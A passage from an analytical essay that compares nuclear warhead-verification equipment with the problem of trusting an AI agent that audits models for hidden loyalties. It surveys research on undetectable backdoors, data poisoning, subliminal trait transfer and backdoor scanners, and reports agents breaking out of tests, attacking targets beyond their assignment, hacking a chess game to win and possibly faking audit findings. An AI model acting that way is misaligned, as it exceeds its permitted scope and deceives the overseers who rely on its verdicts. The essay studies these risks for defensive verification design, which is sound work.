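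*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes the reverse arrangement, in which the inspecting state supplies *n* copies and the inspected state takes apart all but two. It gives the chance of an undetected malicious substitution as 2/(*n*(*n* − 1)), or 2.2% for ten copies. That formula fits a plot that requires both remaining copies to be altered. If the inspecting state altered only one of the ten, that copy would be among the last two 20% of the time.

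All these odds depend on the laboratory recognising an alteration when it sees one, and on an unbroken watch over the copies, which MacArthur and colleagues say can become cumbersome and expensive. Their procedure covers only the case where both states are committed to the agreement. This restriction matters for A and B, because a state that trains a hidden loyalty into its model is not committed to a ban on hidden loyalties.

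### The UK-Norway Initiative

The United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, tried joint development in 2007, when they began to design an information barrier together. Each country built a prototype from the shared design, as Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) reported to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A detector measured gamma rays, and an electronic unit showed a green light if it found the declared material and a red light otherwise, then deleted the measurement. The unit consisted of separate modules made from ordinary commercial parts, so that inspectors could ask the inspected state to swap a module and let them check the one removed.

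The two countries tried both prototypes in June 2009 at a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. They swapped roles, with the Norwegians playing "Torland", a nuclear power dismantling a bomb, and the British playing inspectors from non-nuclear "Luvania". Radioactive cobalt took the place of plutonium.

The inspectors used the barrier four times, and each time it correctly confirmed that the material was there. These results show that the device worked in the field, but they are weak evidence that it would have caught cheating. Torland supplied all the equipment used in the secure area, and the teams only pretended to have authenticated and certified it, which would have been the hardest part of the exercise.

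Some seals also peeled off painted walls, and inspectors at times outnumbered their escorts, so some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised. Both teams still finished with high confidence that they had met their obligations. Norway and the United Kingdom observed that relations grew friendlier during the week and suggested developing a way to measure confidence. This seems wise, since people who have worked together pleasantly for a week may trust each other's equipment more than they should.

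The exercise could not prove that the object was the declared bomb. Arms controllers call this the initialisation problem, and B faces it too, since A could submit a clean version of its model for inspection. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that their barrier was not yet ready for deployment. It had become more complex as they added functions, and they expected this to continue.

### Hardware from one state, firmware from the other

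The two states could also each supply part of the device. *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Benz and Tolk, 2018) proposes identifying the modules that matter most to each party and letting that party supply them in a way the other can still trust.

*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) describes a more specific design, in which the inspected state supplies the hardware that processes the secret measurement and the inspecting state supplies the firmware, the program that runs on it. Each state also provides its own unit for communicating with the user, and these units receive only the non-secret result.

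In this design, the inspected state builds the circuits, so it can be fairly sure they contain no hidden transmitter. The inspecting state writes the program, so it knows which calculation the device should perform. But the hardware could run the program incorrectly when a real warhead is in front of it, and the program could be written to leak a secret through the timing of its result. The design is still a concept, and only trials with opposing teams could show how well it prevents such tricks.

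### Testing a device for tampering

Vavrek and colleagues looked for a way to detect tampering from a device's behaviour. They used fuzz testing, in which testers feed a system random inputs and watch for unexpected results. Before handing over its detector, the inspecting state uses it to measure a radioactive source 100 times, with random settings for things like the amplification and the system clock. It keeps the settings secret, then repeats the sequence when it gets the detector back after the inspection and compares the results.

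Radioactive decay is random, so two readings differ even if nobody has touched the detector. Vavrek and colleagues therefore calculated a number that is close to 1 when two readings differ only by chance, and raised an alarm if it exceeded 2. In the test of the Friday attack, 38 of the 100 comparisons exceeded this limit, because the random clock settings sometimes fell between 2 and 3 pm and triggered the altered routine. No comparison on the untampered detector exceeded it.

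A second attack adjusted the total number of counts toward an expected value. Seventy of the 100 comparisons triggered an alarm, but Vavrek and colleagues had to raise the limit to 4, probably because the detector's response had drifted between the two runs. Even with the higher limit, the untampered detector gave one false alarm, possibly because it had just been switched on.

Both attacks were simple. A more careful attacker could write code that activates only when the detector recognises weapons-grade uranium or plutonium. Vavrek and colleagues tested with caesium, which would never trigger such code. Weapons-grade samples might trigger it, but they would be harder to arrange. Fuzz testing may also be of limited use for information barriers, the devices that most need checking, because they release only one to six bits and so leave little to compare.

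In *Authentication Procedures*, an American task force (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001) warned that a measurement system must not be able to detect which mode it is operating in. If it could, it might give correct results in open tests and different ones behind the barrier.

### Simpler electronics

Processors are especially hard to authenticate. According to Kowitt and colleagues, the chips in an information barrier are likely to contain millions of components around 50 nanometres in size, which are too small for X-ray imaging to show, so a few extra transistors could go unnoticed. Kouzes and colleagues suggested in 2001 that designers might prefer an older processor to a more powerful one with many features that the measurement does not need.

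Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, built a prototype around the 6502, a processor found in many early home computers. It has only about 4,200 transistors, and its 8-micrometre features are roughly 160 times as large as those of modern chips. Its age is also an advantage, because nobody expected it to measure warheads when it was designed, so its designers had no reason to build in a back door for that purpose. But a 6502 still runs software, which the inspecting state would also have to check.

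Kowitt and colleagues' information barrier has no processor or software. It consists of about 500 ordinary analogue components, such as resistors, capacitors and single transistors, all large enough to examine one by one. Only 15 of them handle the raw signal from the detector, so the inspected state knows where its secrets could leak.

The device works because each type of uranium absorbs neutrons of particular energies. A generator sends pulses of neutrons through the object. Lower-energy neutrons travel more slowly, so a neutron's arrival time at the detector reveals its energy. The circuit counts only neutrons that arrive in two agreed time windows and shows the total on a row of lights. Uranium-235 absorbs many neutrons in the first window, and neither of the two types of uranium in the test absorbs unusually many in the second, so the ratio of the counts indicates how much uranium-235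 is present. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam keeps the inspectors from working out the object's exact composition.

In the laboratory, the ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium, which represented a warhead component, and 0.482 for depleted uranium, which represented the hoax. The difference was about six times the statistical uncertainty. However, this result comes from the two days when the neutron generator ran steadily, and the targets were much simpler in shape than a real warhead component.

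The simple circuit did not eliminate the risk of tampering. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could substitute a malicious component in the factory or during shipping, and they leave open how states should verify where the parts came from. They also did not examine how to authenticate the detector, the cables, the power supply or the neutron generator. The simple design is also harder to adapt, because someone must adjust the circuit by hand to look for another material, whereas a digital system only needs new settings.

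### No accepted proof

Arms controllers still have no accepted method of proving that an electronic system is free of hidden vulnerabilities. Kütt and Glaser wrote in 2019 that it had proven difficult to rule out hidden switches and side channels, and that almost thirty years of research had produced no viable and widely accepted system. Vavrek and colleagues still called authentication an open problem in 2024. Kowitt and colleagues consider current inspection techniques unable to confirm that a modern digital chip contains no undeclared logic.

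These are judgements about current technology, but there is also a theoretical limit. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given security property. People can still prove such properties for particular programs, most easily for short, simple ones. For whole measurement systems, Kouzes and colleagues expected the cost of authentication to rise steeply with the required confidence, which could approach 100% but never reach it.

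Treaties have so far admitted only the simplest of these instruments.

| Equipment or method | Furthest stage |
|---|---|
| Neutron detectors for confirming that an object is not nuclear | Part of the inspection rules of START I and New START |
| American information barrier for measuring attributes | Demonstration at Los Alamos in 2000 |
| UK-Norway information barrier | Joint exercise with cobalt in 2009 |
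| System with a 6502 processor | Prototype |
| Hardware and firmware from different states | Design concept |
| Fuzz testing for tampering | Laboratory test against two attacks |
| Analogue information barrier | Laboratory test with uranium |

Kowitt and colleagues write that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantling of nuclear warheads under an agreement with another state, so no one has used the more ambitious devices to inspect a government that had a real warhead to hide.

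### What an AI auditor could and could not borrow

These instruments became easier to trust as their designers removed functions and parts, but an auditing agent is useful because it can do many things, including some that nobody planned. MacArthur and colleagues would bar both states from putting a "black box" into a shared device, meaning any element that the other state does not fully understand. An agent's weights would break this rule because neither state fully understands them, not even the one that trained them. New START also let the inspected state impound any item that it thought could perform functions unrelated to the inspection. An agent that can write software and converse on any subject would give A ample grounds to impound it.

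The states could still keep everything around the agent simple. To protect its secrets, A could focus on the short program that limits the output to one bit, much as a warhead's owner can focus on the 15 components that handle the raw signal in the analogue device. Nuclear experience therefore helps more with certification, in the arms-control sense, than with authentication.

A nuclear arms control specialist would worry about the machine, because a trusted execution environment depends on the kind of modern processor that arms controllers have tried to avoid. A and B could reduce the risk by buying ten machines, choosing one at random to use and taking several of the others apart. This might expose a machine that someone had altered individually, but not a flaw in the chip's design, which all ten would share. It also wouldn't help with the agent, because all its copies have the same faults.

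Storage is less of a problem for software than for detectors. B cannot be sure that a detector is unchanged after a year in A's storeroom, but it can reload the auditor's files and compare their hashes with its own. Brotz calls this an exact comparison.

An exact comparison needs a reference copy that both states already trust. To get one, they need what Brotz calls a functional comparison, in which they list everything the device should do, then check that it does all of this and nothing else. The list is short for a neutron counter, but nobody could write a complete one for an auditing agent or search its billions of weights for functions that are not on the list.

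A and B would have to rely instead on the proficiency test, in which both propose test models, much as escorts and inspectors each chose a place to test the satellite receivers. But that test would miss a fault that appears only with A's real model, just as a test with caesium would miss code that activates only when plutonium is present. Arms controllers can at least consider testing with real plutonium, whereas B has no copy of A's model that it knows to be disloyal.

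## Whether a hidden fault in a neural-network auditor can be ruled out

Supporters of a single agreed auditor say that A and B can trust it because both have inspected it, which is largely true of the code around the agent but not of the agent's billions of weights. The program that reduces the agent's conclusion to one bit might be 50 lines long, so experts from both states can read every line and prove that it releases only "loyalty found" or "no loyalty found". They can't check the weights this way, and a matching hash shows only that both states hold the same file.

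Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has already vetted the model that serves as their trusted third party and found no known vulnerabilities or backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's behaviour when the input contains a secret trigger. A and B can't make this assumption, because either of them might have planted a backdoor.

### Where a fault could come from

The auditor's developers may have made an honest mistake, such as training it on too little text in A's language. Someone may have tampered with its training so that it clears any model whose replies contain a certain phrase, or may have swapped the file after certification. The auditor may also misbehave on its own, for instance by looking for the answers to its proficiency test instead of examining the models.

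| Fault | Checks that help | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Honest flaw | Proficiency test, opposing team, known-answer checks on site | Flaws that appear only with models unlike the test models |
| Tampering during training | Verified training, scans of the weights | Poisoned data, or triggers that nobody tries |
| Tampering after certification | Hashes and attestation | Tampering with the chip that computes the hash |
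| Misbehaviour by the agent | Isolation, few permissions, simple programs that repeat its evidence | Misbehaviour that needs no escape, such as a false clean verdict |

Tampering during training is the hardest of these to detect. A saboteur would leave the agent's results on ordinary models unchanged, so the agent would pass its proficiency test with the same scores. Its hash would also match, because the first hash would be taken after the sabotage.

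### What the undetectability proofs cover

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, studied what a dishonest company could do if a client paid it to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. In their example, a bank buys a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that shows how to change any application slightly so that the classifier approves it. An auditor that sorts models into loyal and disloyal ones is also a classifier.

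They proved two main results. The first applies when a client can only feed inputs to the classifier and read the outputs. Whoever trains the classifier can plant a backdoor in it, and no one without the backdoor's secret key can efficiently find even one input on which it differs from the honest version. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which online banking already relies on.

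The second result also holds when the client has all the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain ways of training simple networks and assumes that some well-studied mathematical problems have no efficient solution. The company runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even if it later reveals those numbers, no efficient test can distinguish them from honestly generated ones.

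The first result doesn't apply here because A and B both have the auditor's weights. If they didn't, and A had built the auditor, a proficiency test with any practical number of models might fail to reveal a backdoor. The second result allows for access to the weights but doesn't extend to large language models. No theorem therefore shows whether an auditing agent of the kind A and B want could hide a perfectly undetectable backdoor.

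Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, later extended the proof to some networks with many layers. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could not reliably distinguish the tampered networks from untampered ones. The proof requires a fixed random first layer, whole-number inputs, and later layers that neither stretch nor squeeze differences between inputs too much. The paper also describes an earlier extension to language models as far from practical.

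This backdoor lets the trainer take any input and find a quite different one that gives almost the same output. An auditor with this backdoor might therefore rate a damning transcript almost the same as a harmless one. Honest networks of this type also have such pairs of inputs, but nobody can find them efficiently. The trainer of the tampered network knows how to find them, and inspecting the weights can't reveal this knowledge.

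*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) identifies a limit on attackers who insert a backdoor only through the labels of a model's training examples. If training can teach the model to recognise the backdoor's triggers, a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule for recognising them through the same training. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this.

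B would not have those examples, and Kaneko points out that access to the weights doesn't supply them. His proof also doesn't cover backdoors planted through the random numbers or by editing the weights directly. The proof would help B most after an inspection had exposed some triggers, because B might then work out the whole rule and check which earlier verdicts it had affected.

### Scanning for backdoors and removing them unseen

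Most practical attacks are cruder than those in the proofs, and scanners find some of them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Because only 13 clean models were tested, the scanner's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about a large auditor.

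The scanner has the suspect model generate text freely, because the model may repeat something it memorised about the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this idea on a different backdoor, and only 1 of 512 samples was related to that backdoor. Another scanner, described in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), recognised all three backdoored models in a small trial but also rated all five clean ones "suspicious". If A and B relied on that scanner and it continued to flag every clean model, they could never approve an auditor.

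It may be easier to detect misbehaviour during an inspection than to rule out a hidden fault beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also cites probes that used activations to detect when a deliberately backdoored model was about to misbehave. They scored above 99% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. The agreed program could run such a probe on the auditor during each inspection, though nobody knows whether it would work on a backdoor planted by a state.

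The two states might also remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for some inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks it to add the two results. The user repeats this several times with different random numbers and takes the most common answer. The program never receives the original question, so a saboteur can't prepare a wrong answer for it.

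Their proofs apply when the correct answers follow, or nearly follow, certain simple mathematical functions. Nobody has such a function for hidden loyalty. A and B could try something similar by having another model reword the target's replies before the auditor reads them. The rewording might destroy a trigger phrase, but it could also remove the small weakness in the grid operator's software that the auditor was supposed to find.

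### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

Programmers have faced a similar problem with compilers, which translate the source code that people write into the machine code that computers run. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler with two hidden alterations. It added a secret password when it translated the login program, and it added both alterations again when it translated a new version of itself. Even if the compiler's source code was clean, anyone who used the altered compiler to rebuild it would still get the altered version. Thompson concluded that reading source code is not enough to make a program trustworthy.

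Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, answered him by building the same program by two routes. Suppose B distrusts compiler X but has its source code. B first compiles this source with an unrelated compiler, Y. The resulting compiler should do the same job as an untampered X, although its machine code will differ. B then uses it to compile X's source again. If X is untampered and always translates the same source in the same way, this second result must match X's executable file byte for byte.

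Compiler Y only has to be free of tampering that would affect this translation. A match shows that the file corresponds to the source code, which people can then read to look for anything malicious.

A trained model's weights correspond to machine code, and the training data, training program and random numbers used to produce them correspond to source code. A and B could agree on all three, each train the auditor at home on its own chips, and compare hashes of the resulting weights.

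### Training the auditor twice

Until recently, repeating a training run on different hardware would have produced slightly different weights, because different chips round differently. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports a language-model training run whose every step others can repeat exactly on different hardware, including Nvidia chips, ordinary processors and Apple computers. The software fixes the order of additions, makes each random number depend only on the seed and its position, and feeds in the data in the same order however many machines take part. The researchers' employer, Gensyn, published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

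The model has only 1.61 billion parameters, and the agents that have done reasonably well at auditing run on much larger models. A and B would also have to share a complete recipe for training a capable model, which both probably consider secret. They might therefore settle for an older recipe and a weaker auditor.

If the two states don't want to pay for two full runs, one of them can train the auditor and keep a log that the other checks. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records a fingerprint of the weights and the data at every update and replays some updates to check them. In a run with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long with the system. The system can also show whether a particular piece of text was part of the training data. However, the fast version assumes that the trainer can't alter or imitate a scrambled program, which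 is a bold assumption if the trainer is a state.

Spot checks are also more likely to catch many forged updates than a few. If B replayed one update in 100 at random, it would have about a 5% chance of missing all of 300 forged updates, but a 99% chance of missing a single one. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few data points may be enough to plant a backdoor, so B would want to replay every step.

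If A chose the random numbers to plant a backdoor of the kind that Goldwasser and colleagues described in 2022, B would reproduce the backdoor by repeating the training exactly. To prevent this, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, that the trainer prove it drew them correctly, or that several parties generate them together. A and B could generate the numbers together using the procedure for drawing late seeds, in which each contributes a secret number.

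The two states would still have to trust the training data, because if the data are poisoned, A and B will both produce the same poisoned auditor. Wheeler's method ends with source code that people can read, but a person who read 160,000 tokens a day would need about 170,000 years to read a training set of ten trillion tokens.

Another option is to train two auditors on different data with different methods. Their weights will never match, so the states can only compare their verdicts. Matching verdicts can still be wrong, because auditors from different developers often make the same errors. Training the auditors differently would still make it harder for one saboteur to corrupt both.

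### Traits that pass through innocent data

Reading the data might not expose the poison anyway. Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass a trait to another model through data unrelated to the trait. They told a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a student, a copy of the same original model, on those numbers. The student often came to prefer the same animal.

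Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect and found it stronger for politicians than for animals. One student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on data from an ordinary teacher. A simple classifier trained to tell a teacher's numbers from ordinary ones did hardly better than guessing. But the effect varied a lot, and a model from the French company Mistral showed almost none.

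A hidden loyalty is more complicated than a preference because it appears only under certain conditions. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether conditional behavior can also spread between models. They trained teacher models to answer in French whenever the question contained a woman's name. Student models trained only on number sequences from the teachers answered in French 23.5% of the time after a woman's name and never after a man's. The teachers' rate after a woman's name was 95.5%, so the behavior was much weaker in the students.

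It's unclear how much this matters outside the laboratory. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the transfer depended on the common shortcut of training a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. The transfer disappeared when they trained all the weights, and usually also when the student model's instructions differed between training and testing.

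Most of the evidence also suggests that the two models must be related for transfer to occur. Dubiński and colleagues saw no transfer from a Qwen model to one from Nvidia, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found none between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. However, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, report a modified form that works between unrelated models.

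This is a reason for A and B not to build the auditor on a base model from either state. If A's target and the auditor came from the same base model, a loyalty might pass into the auditor through any text from A's models that the auditor's developers used for training, including transcripts of earlier inspections. The agent doesn't learn from a target during an inspection, since the machine wipes its memory, but developers may later want to improve it with those transcripts. Using a third country's base model would avoid sharing a base with either state's models, but both states would then have to trust that country's data.

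Some interpretability tools can't be made independent of the target. The tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to describe activations in words starts as a copy of the target. If the target is disloyal, its copy may describe the evidence in a way that hides the disloyalty. B should therefore test such tools on targets that were already disloyal when they were copied.

### Whether a capable agent stays within its task

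An agent may also do things that nobody trained it to do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

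An auditing agent in a proficiency test might do the same, so the organiser should keep the answers and the scoring program on a different machine. Five runs of an auditor count as separate evidence only if the copies can't exchange messages, so each copy needs its own sealed machine.

Isolation can fail through carelessness. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A sealed machine with no network connection and a one-bit output would prevent most such breaches and protect A's secrets, but the agent inside could still give a false verdict.

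Stronger agents may be harder to keep to their task. The UK AI Security Institute tested a version of GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's cyber safeguards in a simulated network. In 29.2% of runs, it attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, as The Next Web reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Two models are too few to show a trend, but A and B should measure this rate for every auditor they consider.

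Some agents also cheat when they can't succeed honestly. Dubiński and colleagues had a Qwen model play chess in a setting where it could win only by hacking the game, for instance by overwriting the board. Without any special training, it tried to hack in 10.9% of games. An auditor told to find a loyalty in a clean model can't succeed honestly either, and it could make up a finding by prefilling the target's answer with incriminating words. A simple program could guard against this by repeating the auditor's question without the prefilled words before it accepts the evidence.

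The states could also take away tools that the agent might misuse, but an agent that can't run code, for instance, may miss many more defects. It would be better to let it run code on a machine that contains only the target.

### Auditing the auditor

A and B could use a second auditing agent to search the first for hidden faults, but then they would need a reason to trust the second, and adding a third would raise the same problem. Such agents did badly on the hardest models in AuditBench, so if one found nothing, that would be only weak evidence that the first agent had no carefully hidden backdoor. If both agents came from the same base model, the second might have the same backdoor as the first.

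The two states don't have to agree on which tools to trust for the final check on the auditor, because each only has to satisfy itself. Each has a copy of the auditor's weights and can examine that copy at home with secret tools that it built and trusts.

But a state that finds a fault may prefer to keep quiet about it. If A discovers a phrase that makes the auditor clear any model, it can put the phrase into its own model's replies. The agreement also covers B's models, so A would risk B finding the same phrase and using it to get its own models cleared. This gives both states some reason to report faults, though a state that thinks it is better than the other at finding faults has less reason to do so. The states could also pay independent researchers for each fault they report.

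### Inspectors can be recruited too

Supporters of the certified agent can reply that nobody can rule out a hidden fault in a person either. An inspector may take a bribe, give in to blackmail or secretly work for the other side. An honest inspector may also be wrong, like the auditors in the British game. A hash can show that the agent is still the one that passed the test, but no vetting can establish that an inspector's loyalties are the same as last year.

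This is a good answer to anyone who demands certainty from the agent, but a backdoor could compromise more inspections than a recruited inspector could. Suppose B has 20 inspectors, A has recruited one of them, and B sends a random pair to each inspection. The recruit would take part in 10% of inspections, always with a colleague who might notice something. If A has planted a backdoor in the certified agent, A can use it in every inspection of its models.

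A also takes a greater risk in trying to recruit a human inspector than in searching the agent for faults. The inspector may report the attempt, and A has to start again when she retires. A can search a copy of the agent in private, and any fault it finds will remain usable until the two states replace the file.
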